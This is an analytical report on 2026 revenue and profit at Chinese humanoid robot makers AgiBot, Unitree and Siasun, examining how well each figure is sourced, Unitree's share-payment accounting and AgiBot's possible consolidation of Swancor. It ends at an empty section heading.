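# Revenue growth at AgiBot and other Chinese humanoid robot makers in 2026

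## What did the companies report in October 2026?

In late October 2026, several Chinese humanoid robot makers reported sharply higher revenue. The state newspaper Global Times published their figures together on 29 October in *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). China has more than 140 companies that make humanoid robots, which have a head, torso and arms like a person's. Some models walk on two legs and others roll on a wheeled base, and most industry counts include both.

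AgiBot had revenue of close to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 billion yuan in all of 2025. Unitree Robotics had revenue of 1.817 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, up 55.71% from the same period in 2025. Siasun Robot & Automation, an older maker of industrial robots, had third-quarter revenue of 986 million yuan, up 76.6%. The newspaper linked the growth to the spread of embodied AI, which is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot.

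The three totals cover six, nine and three months, so they can only be compared for January to June. Unitree's revenue in those months was 1.152 billion yuan, according to 凤凰网科技's *智元机器人2026年上半年营收接近20亿元，累计下线20000台* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site iFeng's technology desk. AgiBot's was about 1.7 times as much, if its figure is right. Siasun's was about 1.45 billion yuan, based on its quarterly filing, 新松机器人's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), in which the company reported 2.437 billion for the first nine months, including 986 million for July to September.

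| Company | Revenue reported | Period in 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Revenue, January–June 2026 | How the company released it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | close to 2 billion yuan | January–June | not given | close to 2 billion yuan | speech by a co-founder |
| Unitree | 1.817 billion yuan | January–September | +55.71% | 1.152 billion yuan | quarterly report of a listed company |
| Siasun | 986 million yuan | July–September | +76.60% | about 1.45 billion yuan | quarterly report of a listed company |

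### The three companies

AgiBot (智元, or Zhiyuan, in Chinese) is the youngest of the three. The company gives February 2023 as its founding date in a press release about a Beijing conference (AGIBOT, 2026). Its best-known founder is Peng Zhihui, now president and chief technology officer, who once worked at Huawei, the telecoms company, under its "genius youth" recruitment scheme. Besides full-size, half-size and wheeled humanoids, AgiBot's range includes four-legged robots and cleaning robots, according to AAP's *The First Hong Kong Embodied AI Industry Summit and AGIBOT Partner Conference* (2026).

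AgiBot appears to be a private company. *智元上半年营收近20亿元 回应“AI击穿具身智能* (2026), from the business news outlet Caixin (财新网), gives a stock code for Unitree but none for AgiBot. However, AgiBot, its core team and a related firm control Swancor, a listed company that makes specialty resins for products such as wind-turbine blades. They bought at least 63.62% of it, and Peng is its chairman, according to 智东西's *稚晖君掌舵的公司，半年营收8亿* (2026). Swancor is also developing home robots, which had brought in no revenue by the end of June.

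Unitree, which makes humanoid and four-legged robots, began trading on 19 August 2026 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies (高, 2026, *宇树科技发布第三季度报告*). Its October results were its first since the listing. Revenue had grown from 393 million yuan in 2024 to 1.699 billion in 2025, and Caixin reported the 2026 figures as a slowdown from that pace (财新网, 2026, *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降*).

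Siasun, by contrast, has worked in industrial robotics for more than twenty years. Its shares trade in Shenzhen, and its largest shareholder is a state-owned company with 25.18%. It sells factory robots, automated assembly and warehouse systems, and chip-making equipment. It set up an embodied AI institute only in 2025 and has since developed a two-legged humanoid, a wheeled one and a two-armed upper body. Siasun told the China Business Journal that third-quarter revenue jumped because customers signed off on overseas projects faster and sales of chip-making equipment rose. The newspaper's article, *新松机器人前三季度增收不增利* (东方财富网, 2026), describes the humanoids as products in reserve.

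Siasun is an odd member of the list. Its third-quarter revenue did rise 76.6%, but the company's explanation for the increase does not involve humanoids. Growth was also much weaker over the first nine months, at 9.87%, which implies that first-half revenue fell by roughly 13%.

### Where each number comes from

AgiBot gave its figures in a speech at its annual Innovation Day in Shanghai on 29 October. Peng said the company had shipped 9,700 robots in the first half, had taken in close to 2 billion yuan and had built 20,000 robots by September. The published accounts of the speech include only a rounded total for revenue, with no profit figure and no breakdown by customer, product or country.

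It is also unclear whether the total includes Swancor's sales. 第一财经's *今年上半年智元整体收入近20亿元* (2026), from the business news service Yicai, reports that Peng described it as the company's "overall" revenue, which could mean either. Swancor had revenue of 803 million yuan in the same six months, nearly all of it from a business that long predates AgiBot. If AgiBot adds those sales to its own, as companies often do with firms they control, robots account for a good deal less than 2 billion yuan.

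Unitree's and Siasun's numbers come from quarterly reports, which China requires of listed companies. In Siasun's report, the board and senior managers guarantee that the contents are true, accurate and complete, and accept legal liability for them, although no auditor had checked the quarterly accounts. The report gives revenue of 986,092,674.17 yuan, along with profit, cash flow, debts and unsold stock, so readers can check whether growth brought in cash. Siasun's growth did not, as its operations used 644 million yuan of cash in nine months.

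AgiBot's figure of "close to 2 billion" is a claim by an interested party, but the Global Times article listed it alongside figures from two sets of accounts that carry legal liability. The figure may still be right, since a founder who misstated revenue on stage in front of the national business press would be taking a large risk.

The speech also contained two robot counts that measure different things. AgiBot's 9,700 for the first half is shipments, meaning robots delivered to customers in that period. Its 20,000 is cumulative production, meaning every robot the company has ever built, sold or not. The shipments figure has some outside support. AGIBOT (2026) attributes it to the research firm Counterpoint, which put AgiBot's share of world shipments above 43%. However, the rival firm IDC counted just over 8,600 and a share of about 35%, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

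The Global Times calls the 20,000 machines "general-purpose AI humanoid robots", but the Chinese accounts by iFeng and Yicai call them "general-purpose AI robots" and "embodied AI robots", with no word for humanoid. AgiBot also makes four-legged and cleaning robots, so the 20,000 may well include some of those.

### Profit, and what the article left out

Net profit is what remains for a company's shareholders after all costs and taxes, including one-off items. The Global Times reported that Unitree's net profit for the first nine months "surged 270.54 percent" to 387 million yuan. The article also reported that revenue rose 69.93% in the third quarter, but it omitted the 17.37% fall in net profit that quarter, to 113 million yuan, which is in the same filing.

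Unitree's 270.54% rise in net profit is measured against an unusually low figure for 2025. In the first nine months of that year, the company recorded about 349 million yuan of one-off costs for payments made in shares, according to Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). Those costs reduced net profit for the period to little more than 100 million yuan. Chinese listed companies must also publish an adjusted net profit, which excludes one-off gains and losses. By that measure, Unitree's profit for the first nine months of 2026 fell by 18.78% from a year earlier.

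Unitree attributed the rise in net profit to the previous year's share payments and to higher gross profit from higher sales. The Global Times article reported the percentage without this explanation.

The article also leaves out Siasun's losses. Siasun lost 129 million yuan in the third quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, and 318 million over nine months. The accounts of Peng's speech give no profit or loss for AgiBot, so there was no figure to include. The other company in the article, which is about rapid growth, earned less in the latest quarter than a year before.

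### Why sales grew, according to the people quoted

The Global Times took its explanation from one analyst, Wang Peng, an associate research fellow at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences. Wang gave three causes: the leading companies can now mass-produce robots, Chinese customers are finding more uses for them, and overseas sales are rising. Wang added that the industry used to depend on demonstration orders and government-backed pilot projects but now sells into "genuine commercial scenarios", with regular use in industry, cultural tourism, research and education. Wang also said top companies are moving from selling machines to selling complete systems with long-term service. The article gives no figures to support these claims.

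Mass production is the easiest of the three to believe, given AgiBot's 20,000 robots, but it explains only how a company can fill its orders, not why customers placed them. At the Innovation Day, reporters asked Peng Zhihui what prevents the deployment of robots by the ten thousand. He replied that AgiBot could already build tens of thousands a year and that the constraint was customers' willingness to pay (高, 2026, *AI·具身会客厅｜对话智元联合创始人、总裁兼CTO彭志辉*). Customers used to ask whether a robot worked at all, he said, and now ask whether they can afford to run it over its whole life.

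The claim about commercial use seems to conflict with Caixin's report that Unitree's robots are used mainly for commercial shows and research and have yet to enter production work on a large scale. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Wang Peng's list of regular uses includes cultural tourism, research and education, and a robot that performs at a tourist site falls under "commercial scenarios" in one account and "shows" in the other. The accounts still differ on factory work, and on whether sales to theme parks and laboratories can keep growing without it.

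Information on overseas sales is limited. An unnamed person familiar with AgiBot told iFeng that foreign markets, particularly Europe, contributed to the company's sales growth because few finished robots of this kind are available there. Siasun also credits foreign projects for growth, but in its established businesses.

The article ends with a warning from unnamed industry insiders, who told the newspaper that large-scale production "is not the finish line of commercialization" and that the value of these robots lies in long, steady work in factories, shopping malls and other real sites. Unitree gave investors a similar warning on 26 October, saying that the humanoid industry was still at an early stage of commercialisation, according to 金融界's round-up of that evening's company announcements, *今日晚间重要公告抢先看* (2026). *宇树科技Q3营收同比增长69.93%，扣非净利润下降17.42%* (张, 2026) reports that Unitree's share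 price had just risen by more than 65% in seven trading days, which gave the company some reason to cool expectations.

AgiBot was less consistent. It told the Global Times that its figures showed its ability to make robots on a large scale "and crucially, to deploy them effectively". Revenue and production totals cannot show effective deployment, because a robot that sits idle after delivery adds as much to both as one that works every day. Peng conceded this in the interview, saying that ten thousand finished robots were a victory only for manufacturing until they were put to work.

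To address this gap, Peng introduced AgiBot's own measure, called Worken, at the event. It multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work without human control and by a ratio for how efficiently they produce. A robot in a storeroom would score zero, and so would one that a person steers all day. Customers could learn a good deal from the measure if AgiBot defines the efficiency ratio strictly and lets outsiders check the hours. According to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026), the company is testing it at the Kuanzhai Alleys tourist district, Chimelong's tourist attractions, Longqi's production lines and Shangri-La hotels. Gasgoo's account of the launch includes the formula but no score for any of these sites.

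## How fast has AgiBot grown, and how well is its revenue documented?

AgiBot's revenue rose from about 300,000 yuan in 2023 to close to 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. The company has published no audited accounts for any of that period. The available figures are a few round numbers, most of them from speeches by two founders. Peng Zhihui announced the half-year total, and Deng Taihua, the chairman and chief executive, gave the earlier figures.

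Deng gave AgiBot's revenue for its first three years at the company's partner conference in April 2026. *China’s AgiBot Targets USD1.4 Billion of Revenue for 2027 on Ecosystem Push* (Hu, 2026) reported the figures as 300,000 yuan for 2023, 60 million for 2024 and 1.1 billion for 2025. *从B站UP主到500亿上市公司，33岁天才少年再闯港交所* (林 and 王, 2026), in the magazine China Entrepreneur, reported the 2025 figure from the same speech as 1.05 billion, so the 1.1 billion seems to be rounded.

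The only figure for a single quarter is "over 1 billion yuan" for January to March 2026, and it is less well sourced than the rest. It appears in an article for the South Korean news agency Newspim by 배 (2026), in *[中 하드테크 IPO 빅뱅] ⑮애지봇, '3중 수익엔진' 앞세워 퀀텀점프*, and in the China Entrepreneur piece. Neither article names its source for the figure.

| Period | Revenue in yuan | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
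| 2023 (founded in February) | about 300,000 | Deng's speech, April 2026 |
| 2024 | about 60 million | Deng's speech, April 2026 |
| 2025 | 1.05 billion | Deng's speech, April 2026 |
| January–March 2026 | over 1 billion | press reports that name no source |
| January–June 2026 | close to 2 billion | Peng's speech, October 2026 |

The early growth rates mean little because they start from a very small base. AgiBot had six prototypes in 2023 and began mass production only in August 2024, according to 蓝鲸新闻's *稚晖君和智元的“三年级”* (2026). Revenue in 2024 was 200 times that of 2023, and it rose about 17-fold in 2025. 배 writes that revenue grew twenty-fold every year, which matches neither figure. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 1.9 times that of all of 2025.

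AgiBot has not given its revenue for the first half of 2025, so year-on-year growth can only be roughly estimated, using shipments. In September, AgiBot told Yicai that it had shipped more than 8,600 robots in the first half of 2026, which it described as tenfold growth, according to Hu's *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树* (2026). That implies it shipped about 860 robots a year earlier, which would have brought in less than 200 million yuan at the average revenue per robot for 2025. If so, AgiBot earned more than four-fifths of its 2025 revenue in the second half of that year, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than double that second-half figure.

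### The second quarter

Growth seems to have stopped after March. If AgiBot's revenue was over 1 billion yuan in the first quarter and just under 2 billion in the first half, it was less than 1 billion in the second quarter. 배 also writes that first-quarter revenue exceeded the total for 2025, which would put first-quarter revenue above 1.05 billion yuan and second-quarter revenue below 0.95 billion, a fall of more than 9%.

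All of this depends on a first-quarter figure that AgiBot has not confirmed, but the figure is plausible. Deng said in April that AgiBot's cumulative total rose from 5,000 robots at the end of 2025 to 10,000 on 31 March. At the average revenue per robot for 2025, the additional 5,000 robots would bring in about 1.02 billion yuan. The research firm China Insights Consultancy has also ranked AgiBot by its first-quarter revenue, so it must have had some figure for it.

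The robot counts are also consistent with a flat second quarter. If Deng's totals are shipments, as Hu calls them, AgiBot shipped 5,000 robots in the first quarter and 4,700 in the second, for a half-year total of 9,700. However, Deng was probably counting robots built, because the totals are so close to AgiBot's production milestones. The 5,000th robot left the line on 8 December, the 10,000th on 30 March and the 15,000th on 28 June, according to *智元机器人干翻宇树科技，拿下全球第一* (刘, 2026). The second batch of 5,000 took 112 days and the third took 90.

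So AgiBot was building robots about 25% faster in the spring, while its revenue was flat or falling. Unsold stock explains little of this, since the company built about 10,000 robots in the first half of the year and shipped 9,700. A shift towards cheaper models could explain it, and so could seasonal demand, since robot performances peak around the Lunar New Year holiday in February. AgiBot's leasing company charged 5,499 yuan a day for one half-size humanoid around the holiday and about 3,000 by October, according to *具身新王不好当* (光子星球, 2026). One quarter without growth is weak evidence about such a young company, but projecting full-year revenue from "nearly double 2025 in six months" assumes growth within the half that the reported figures do not show.

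### Revenue per robot

AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 works out to about 206,000 yuan (roughly $31,000) per robot shipped, based on revenue of close to 2 billion yuan and shipments of 9,700 robots. China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) reported that the research firm Omdia counted 5,168 AgiBot robots for 2025 and ranked the company first in the world. AgiBot's 2025 revenue of 1.05 billion yuan works out to about 203,000 yuan per robot. First-half shipments were 1.88 times the total for all of 2025 and revenue was 1.90 times as high, so nearly all of the growth came from selling more robots.

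Other robot counts change the result somewhat. AgiBot's own September figure of 8,600 robots gives revenue of 233,000 yuan per robot for the first half. Deng's totals imply only about 4,000 robots for 2025, which gives 263,000 yuan per robot. Depending on the counts used, revenue per robot rose by up to 15% or fell by up to 22%. Even a 15% rise would explain only a small part of the revenue growth.

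The 206,000 yuan figure is not the price of a robot, because some of the revenue comes from other sources, including robotic hands, data and rentals. The count of 9,700 may also be too narrow, since it matches a research firm's count of humanoids alone, while the revenue covers every machine AgiBot sells. And if AgiBot ships a robot to its own leasing company, that robot adds to shipments without a sale to an outside customer.

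The average also mixes very different machines. AgiBot said its first 5,000 robots comprised 1,742 full-size humanoids, 1,846 half-size ones and 1,412 wheeled robots with two arms, 刘 reports. The half-size X2 stands 1.31 metres tall and performs, guides visitors and works in schools. The wheeled G2 does precise factory work and costs much more, judging by one framework order. 배 describes that order as about 1,000 robots for several hundred million yuan. There is no published breakdown for 2026. If AgiBot cut the price of every model but sold a larger share of expensive ones, the average could stay at 200,000 yuan and outsiders would not see the cuts.

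### What the revenue may include

AgiBot has four lines of robots: Yuanzheng (full-size humanoids), Lingxi (half-size humanoids), Jingling (wheeled robots with arms) and Kuotuo (four-legged robots). It also sells robotic hands. According to 배, AgiBot's business plan is to earn money from the same robot three times. It sells the machine, sells data that robots collect at work to developers of robot AI, and leases robots to customers.

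Separate subsidiaries run much of this. AgiBot set up five between April 2025 and early 2026, according to *智元冲刺港股IPO，备战具身智能淘汰赛*, an article on the technology news site TMTPost (钛媒体). Each can raise its own money from investors.

| Subsidiary | Business | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Qingtianzu | robot leasing | runs a rental platform |
| Lingjie Dian | robotic hands | had delivered 8,000 by the end of March 2026 |
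| Mifeng (Maniformer) | data for training robot AI | plans capacity of 10 million hours of data in 2026 |
| AgiBot Kuotuo | four-legged robots | Deng runs it himself |
| Zhiding | cleaning robots | none reported |

How much of this counts toward AgiBot's total depends on which companies it controls, because a parent company includes the revenue of every company it controls and removes sales between them. If AgiBot controls Qingtianzu, group revenue includes the rent that Qingtianzu's customers pay but not AgiBot's robot sales to Qingtianzu. AgiBot still controls Mifeng, according to *智元是时候看回启元了* (白, 2026). The press reports do not give the size of AgiBot's stake in the other subsidiaries.

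Besides its subsidiaries, AgiBot holds smaller stakes in a wider group of companies. Deng told the April conference that it had invested in more than 20 young companies in a year and a half, and 배 counts at least 17 joint ventures. AgiBot's revenue excludes the revenue of companies it doesn't control, but it can include sales to them, and some of them buy its robots.

China Insights Consultancy calls AgiBot the world's largest maker of "general-purpose AI robots" by revenue in both 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The category must be narrow, because Unitree's total revenue in 2025 was 1.699 billion yuan, compared with AgiBot's 1.05 billion.

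### Swancor and the Qiyuan brand

The largest uncertainty in the half-year total is Swancor, the listed resin maker. 林 and 王 report that AgiBot's side paid about 2.1 billion yuan for control of it in 2025, twice AgiBot's revenue for that year. The buyers acquired some shares by agreement with existing holders and the rest through a public offer. AgiBot denied that it was seeking a back-door listing, in which a private company goes public by moving its business into a listed one. According to 白, the buyers also said they had no plan for such a listing within 36 months.

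Swancor has instead started its own robot business. Its Qiyuan brand sells to individuals and families, while AgiBot sells mainly to companies and institutions. Qiyuan launched two robots on 20 September 2026, with prices from 19,999 yuan and deliveries from 1 October. The Q1 is an 88-centimetre humanoid that folds into a backpack, and the T1 switches between humanoid and four-legged forms. By the end of June, Swancor had taken 210 million yuan in advance payments for robots, according to *喊出2028年机器人业务增7倍，半年净亏1.67亿的上纬新材底气在哪？* (魏, 2026). A company can book such payments as revenue only once it delivers.

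Whether AgiBot counts Swancor's 803 million yuan of sales as its own depends on who controls Zhiyuan Hengyue, the partnership that was the main buyer of Swancor. AgiBot's operating company and core team set up the partnership, 智东西 reported. It held 58.62% of Swancor at the end of June, according to 每日经济新闻's *机器人风口下的上纬新材* (2026). If AgiBot controls the partnership, it has to include Swancor in its group accounts. If the founders control it personally, Swancor is a related party and its sales are excluded. AgiBot has not disclosed which applies, or whether Peng's total followed the same rule.

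AgiBot's growth looks different depending on whether its revenue totals include Swancor's resin sales. Without Swancor's sales, first-half revenue would be about 1.2 billion yuan, or 123,000 yuan per robot. If the 2025 total contained no resin sales, revenue per robot would have fallen by about 40%, and AgiBot would have sold far more robots in the first half than in all of 2025 for only slightly more revenue. The second quarter would still look flat, because Swancor's sales were similar in both quarters, at 418 million yuan in the first and 385 million in the second.

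There is little evidence either way. IDC put AgiBot's first-half humanoid revenue above Unitree's, according to Hu, but even 1.2 billion yuan is more than Unitree earned from all its products in that period. 배 names Swancor among AgiBot's publicly traded partners, not its subsidiaries, which is at most a hint.

### Losses

AgiBot lost 103 million yuan in 2023, 95.36 million in 2024 and 83.54 million in 2025, according to two articles, one by 林 and one by 王 and 白. Neither cites a filing. The figures are precise enough to suggest that someone copied them from a set of accounts, but readers cannot check which accounts or whether an auditor signed them.

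If these figures are right, AgiBot's losses barely changed while its sales rose sharply. The loss was more than one and a half times revenue in 2024 and about 8% of revenue in 2025. Deng attributes this to research costs, which are largely fixed, so the research cost per robot falls as AgiBot sells more. Deng expects losses to keep narrowing and then profits to rise quickly, but told the April conference that AgiBot "isn't in a hurry to pursue profitability". 배 reports that AgiBot aims internally to break even in 2027 or 2028.

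Deng's argument holds only if research spending grows more slowly than gross profit from robot sales, and AgiBot has published neither its research budget nor its margins. Its plans are expensive. It told Caixin that its computing cluster for training AI models would approach 10,000 chips this year. In April it also promised 2 billion yuan over five years for research, training and support for partners. That averages 400 million yuan a year, nearly five times the 2025 loss, although some may go into investments that do not count as costs.

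Swancor could also delay the break-even point. It lost 167 million yuan in the first half of 2026, after spending 164 million on robot research. If AgiBot includes Swancor in its accounts, AgiBot's share of that loss could be around 100 million yuan, more than the loss it reported for all of 2025.

Peng said in April that AgiBot could sustain itself and did not urgently need outside money. A company that is losing money can sustain itself for a while if it has cash in the bank or customers pay early. By October, however, 光子星球 was reporting that AgiBot had begun to raise another 1 to 1.5 billion yuan.

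### What a prospectus would add

AgiBot began preparing for a Hong Kong listing in July 2026, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Launches Hong Kong IPO Process* (2026). A listing would require a prospectus with several years of audited accounts. For example, the draft listing document of 上海曦智科技 (2026), another Shanghai technology company, contains an accountants' report on three years of the group's balance sheets, results and cash flows. A much smaller robot company, which makes industrial robots, has already published its revenue for each of the last three years in its draft listing document (2026). Its 2025 revenue was 339.7 million yuan, about a third of AgiBot's.

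A list of the companies in the group would settle the Swancor question. Revenue by product would separate robots from hands, data and rentals, and dividing it by units sold would give actual average prices. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the goods, would test Deng's claim that scale leads to profit.

Receivables, the money that customers owe for goods already delivered, would show how much of its revenue AgiBot had collected in cash. If receivables grew faster than sales, AgiBot might be shipping robots to customers who pay late or can't pay.

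Related-party sales would probably be examined most closely. 林 and 王 quote an industry insider on a common arrangement in which a robot maker sells robots to a data-collection centre, where people guide them through tasks to record training data, and later buys the data. The maker books the sale as revenue and the purchase as research spending. Both are counted in net profit, so the arrangement does not hide a loss, but it raises revenue and gross margin.

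According to 白, Hong Kong's listing rules for specialist technology companies require revenue to have commercial substance and exclude paper transactions and income from unrelated businesses. Resin sales would presumably fail that test even if AgiBot's group accounts included them. 林 and 王 cite a report that auditors preparing a leading embodied AI company, which the report did not name, for a listing cut its revenue by half because nearly half came from related parties and miscellaneous sales. 白 estimates from public tenders that AgiBot relies less on such sales than some of its rivals do, but had no breakdown by customer to confirm this.

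## Why did Unitree's profit fall while its revenue rose?

Unitree's costs grew faster than its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent three and a half times as much on research as a year earlier, and its gross margin fell. Net profit was 113 million yuan on revenue of 665 million. That was about half the second quarter's profit of 224 million, according to 胡's *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (2026).

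Profit before tax fell 27.78% to 112 million yuan, Caixin reported, while net profit fell 17.37%. Net profit was almost the same amount as profit before tax, so Unitree recorded almost no tax for the quarter, compared with roughly 19 million yuan a year earlier. The most likely reason is that China lets companies deduct more than the full amount of their research spending from taxable income. The fall in net profit therefore understates how much the business's earnings shrank.

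The quarters of 2026 look quite different. The first-quarter figures below come from the draft prospectus that Unitree published in May (宇树科技, *招股说明书*, 2026). Most of the second-quarter figures are differences between two reported totals.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue (million yuan) | Change on a year earlier | Gross margin | Adjusted net profit (million yuan) | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
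| First | 423 | +68% | 58.4% | 40 | −53% |
| Second | 729 | +39% | about 54.5% | about 204 | about −6% |
| Third | 665 | +70% | 50.6% | 105 | −17% |

### Growth in 2026 and 2025

Unitree's revenue rose by 332.64% in 2025 and by 55.71% in the first nine months of 2026. Part of the slowdown comes from measuring growth against a larger base, but the increase in yuan also shrank. It was about 925 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025, judging by the quarterly figures in the prospectus, and about 650 million in the same months of 2026.

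Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026) describes third-quarter revenue as accelerating, since its year-on-year growth of 69.93% was well above the nine-month rate. Most of that acceleration reflects a weak third quarter in 2025, when revenue fell about 25% from the second quarter. In 2026, revenue also fell between the second and third quarters, but by only 8.82%.

Unitree revised its prospectus between March and May, adding a notice that profit was falling and moving slower growth to the top of its list of special risks, according to 环球网's *宇树科技冲A前夕* (2026). The May version also forecast first-half revenue of 1.052 to 1.128 billion yuan and adjusted net profit of 236 to 283 million. Actual revenue was above the forecast range, at 1.152 billion, but adjusted net profit was near the bottom of its range, at about 244 million.

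### The share payment behind the 270% rise

One accounting entry in June 2025 explains nearly all of the gap between the 270.54% rise in nine-month net profit and the 18.78% fall in adjusted net profit.

When a company sells shares to employees for less than they are worth, accounting rules treat the discount as pay, and the company has to record it as an expense even though it spends no cash. A partnership that holds Unitree shares for employees bought new ones at face value, for about 145,000 yuan. Unitree recorded an expense of 349.07 million yuan for the discount and included all of it in administrative expenses for that period.

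Unitree at first recorded no cost. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, controls the partnership and has promised to transfer the shares to employees, so the company reasoned that the cost would arise only when he transferred them. The board later decided that the partnership had already received something of value and corrected the accounts.

The published growth rates imply that Unitree's net profit was about 104 million yuan for the first nine months of 2025. The tax line in the prospectus suggests that Unitree got no tax relief on the share payment, so the full 349 million yuan can be added back to net profit.

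| January–September, million yuan | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net profit | about 104 | 387 | +270.54% |
| Share payment, added back | 349 | none | |
| Net profit without the share payment | about 454 | 387 | about −15% |
| Other one-off gains, removed | about 24 | about 38 | |
| Adjusted net profit | about 430 | 349 | −18.78% |

If Unitree had kept its original accounting, it would have reported a profit fall of about 15%. The remaining few percentage points come from other one-off gains, which for Unitree are mostly government grants and returns on spare cash. These gains were larger in 2026, so removing them lowers that year's profit more.

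The share payment came in the first half of 2025 and turned an adjusted profit of 302 million yuan into a net loss of 32 million. It does not affect the third-quarter comparison, in which adjusted net profit fell by 17.42%, almost the same percentage as net profit.

Unitree may record more such costs. Under the staff share plan, Wang must award at least half of his holding in the partnership within two calendar years, starting three years after the listing. Unitree will have to record a cost based on the shares' value at that time, and it told investors that the amounts could significantly hurt its results.

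### Where the extra revenue went

Unitree's cost of sales for the first nine months rose about 78%, from 470 to 836 million yuan, according to the October filing as reported in *宇树科技Q3营收同比增长69.93%，扣非净利润下降17.42%，研发费用激增249.58%* (张, 2026). Gross profit still grew by 284 million yuan, but three other kinds of cost together grew by more than that.

| January–September, million yuan | 2025 | 2026 | Effect on profit |
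|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,167 | 1,817 | |
| Gross profit | 697 | 981 | +284 |
| Research | 90 | 263 | −173 |
| Selling | 76 | 230 | −154 |
| Administration, without the share payment | 32 | 74 | −42 |
| Profit after these costs | 499 | 414 | −84 |

The remaining 84 million yuan is close to the 81 million yuan drop in adjusted net profit, so these items account for nearly all of the drop.

Research spending increased the most. Unitree attributed the increase to AI models for its robots, the computing power to train them, a bigger research team and new products. The company spent 127 million yuan on research in the third quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in the whole first half. Research spending rose from 9.28% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 19.10% a year later. It will probably keep rising, because Unitree plans to put about 2 billion yuan from its IPO into AI models, compared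 with the 145 million yuan it spent on all research in 2025.

Selling expenses tripled to 230 million yuan as Unitree hired more sales staff and paid for publicity around the Spring Festival Gala, the state television show broadcast at Lunar New Year. Most of the gala spending came in the first quarter. It helps explain why adjusted net profit that quarter was less than half the year-earlier figure, but it does little to explain the third quarter.

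Administrative costs appear to have dropped by 80%, from 381 million to 73.5 million yuan, because the earlier figure includes the share payment. Without that payment, they more than doubled.

Unitree's profit fell because its gross margin dropped from 59.7% to 54.0% in the same year that the three kinds of spending grew faster than revenue. The spending had the larger effect. If Unitree had kept its 2025 margin on its 2026 revenue, it would have earned about 104 million yuan more, and profit after these costs would have risen by about 4%. If the spending had instead only kept pace with revenue, profit would have risen by about a third, even with the lower margin. The table has no separate line for the fall in margin because gross profit already reflects it.

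### Humanoids, four-legged robots and parts

Unitree mainly made four-legged robots until 2025, when humanoids became its largest product. The prospectus breaks down sales by product for three years, with the number of robots sold and the average revenue per robot.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanoids:** revenue (million yuan) | 3 | 107 | 868 |
| Robots sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
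| Average revenue per robot (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Gross margin | 87.67% | 69.26% | 63.18% |
| **Four-legged robots:** revenue (million yuan) | 119 | 231 | 698 |
| Robots sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average revenue per robot (yuan) | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Gross margin | 43.71% | 51.65% | 56.72% |
| **Parts:** revenue (million yuan) | 27 | 45 | 104 |
| Gross margin | 48.76% | 56.94% | 59.36% |

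Average revenue per humanoid fell by 36% in 2025. One reason was the G1, a medium-sized model launched in 2024 that costs less than the full-size H1 and soon outsold it. Unitree also cut prices during 2025, saying that its costs had come down and many new competitors had entered the market. The average cost of making a humanoid fell by about 23%, to 61,000 yuan, but gross profit per humanoid still fell from about 180,000 yuan to about 105,000.

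Unitree's total gross profit from humanoids still rose in 2025, from 74 to 548 million yuan, because it sold nearly thirteen times as many at the lower prices. Four-legged robots also became more profitable, because the cost of making one fell by 16% while the average price fell by only 6%. The company's overall gross margin therefore rose, even though its margin on humanoids fell.

The overall gross margin also fell in 2026, and was 50.6% in the third quarter. A change in the mix of products sold could not alone have brought it that low, because humanoids, four-legged robots and parts each had a gross margin above 56% in 2025. The margin on at least one of the three must have fallen, but coverage of the October report has only company-wide totals, so it doesn't show which.

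The obvious possible cause is that Unitree sold its humanoids for less. Counterpoint counted more than 7,000 Unitree humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, Z Finance reported. At the 2025 average price of 166,400 yuan, they would have brought in about 1.16 billion yuan, which is more than Unitree's revenue from all its products in those months. If the count is roughly right, the average price must have dropped. It was around 85,000 yuan if humanoids made up about half of revenue, as in 2025, or around 110,000 yuan if they made up two-thirds.

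The average price can halve without cuts to individual models if customers choose smaller robots, and Unitree had launched one in 2025, the R1, from 39,900 yuan. The company said in May that the selling prices of its main products had not changed much since December. Rising costs may also have reduced profit, since Unitree reported a sharp increase in the price of memory chips.

### Price competition

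Small humanoids such as the R1 earn Unitree little gross profit per robot. List prices in China normally include 13% value-added tax, so Unitree would record about 35,300 yuan of revenue for an R1 sold at 39,900. At a gross margin of 50%, its gross profit would be about 17,700 yuan. Unitree would have to sell six R1s to match the gross profit on the average humanoid it sold in 2025.

Competitors charge even less. Swancor's backpack-sized Q1 starts at 19,999 yuan, half the R1's launch price. 环球网 reported that the cheapest humanoids had already dropped below 10,000 yuan in 2025, from several hundred thousand. These machines compete for sales to schools, families and small businesses, which may care more about having a robot that walks and dances than about which one they buy, though they do not compete directly with full-size humanoids for laboratories.

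Unitree described another way a price war could start in its prospectus. Many customers rent robots for events, and rental companies buy robots to meet that demand. If the demand fades, those companies stop buying, and the makers have to cut prices to keep their production lines busy. AgiBot's rental rates had already fallen by October.

Unitree's four-legged robots may be under pressure too. 胡 notes that they face several new competitors as well as Unitree's established rival, DEEP Robotics (云深处). These robots brought in more than 40% of Unitree's revenue in 2025 and had the lowest margin of its three main product groups.

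### Cash and unsold stock

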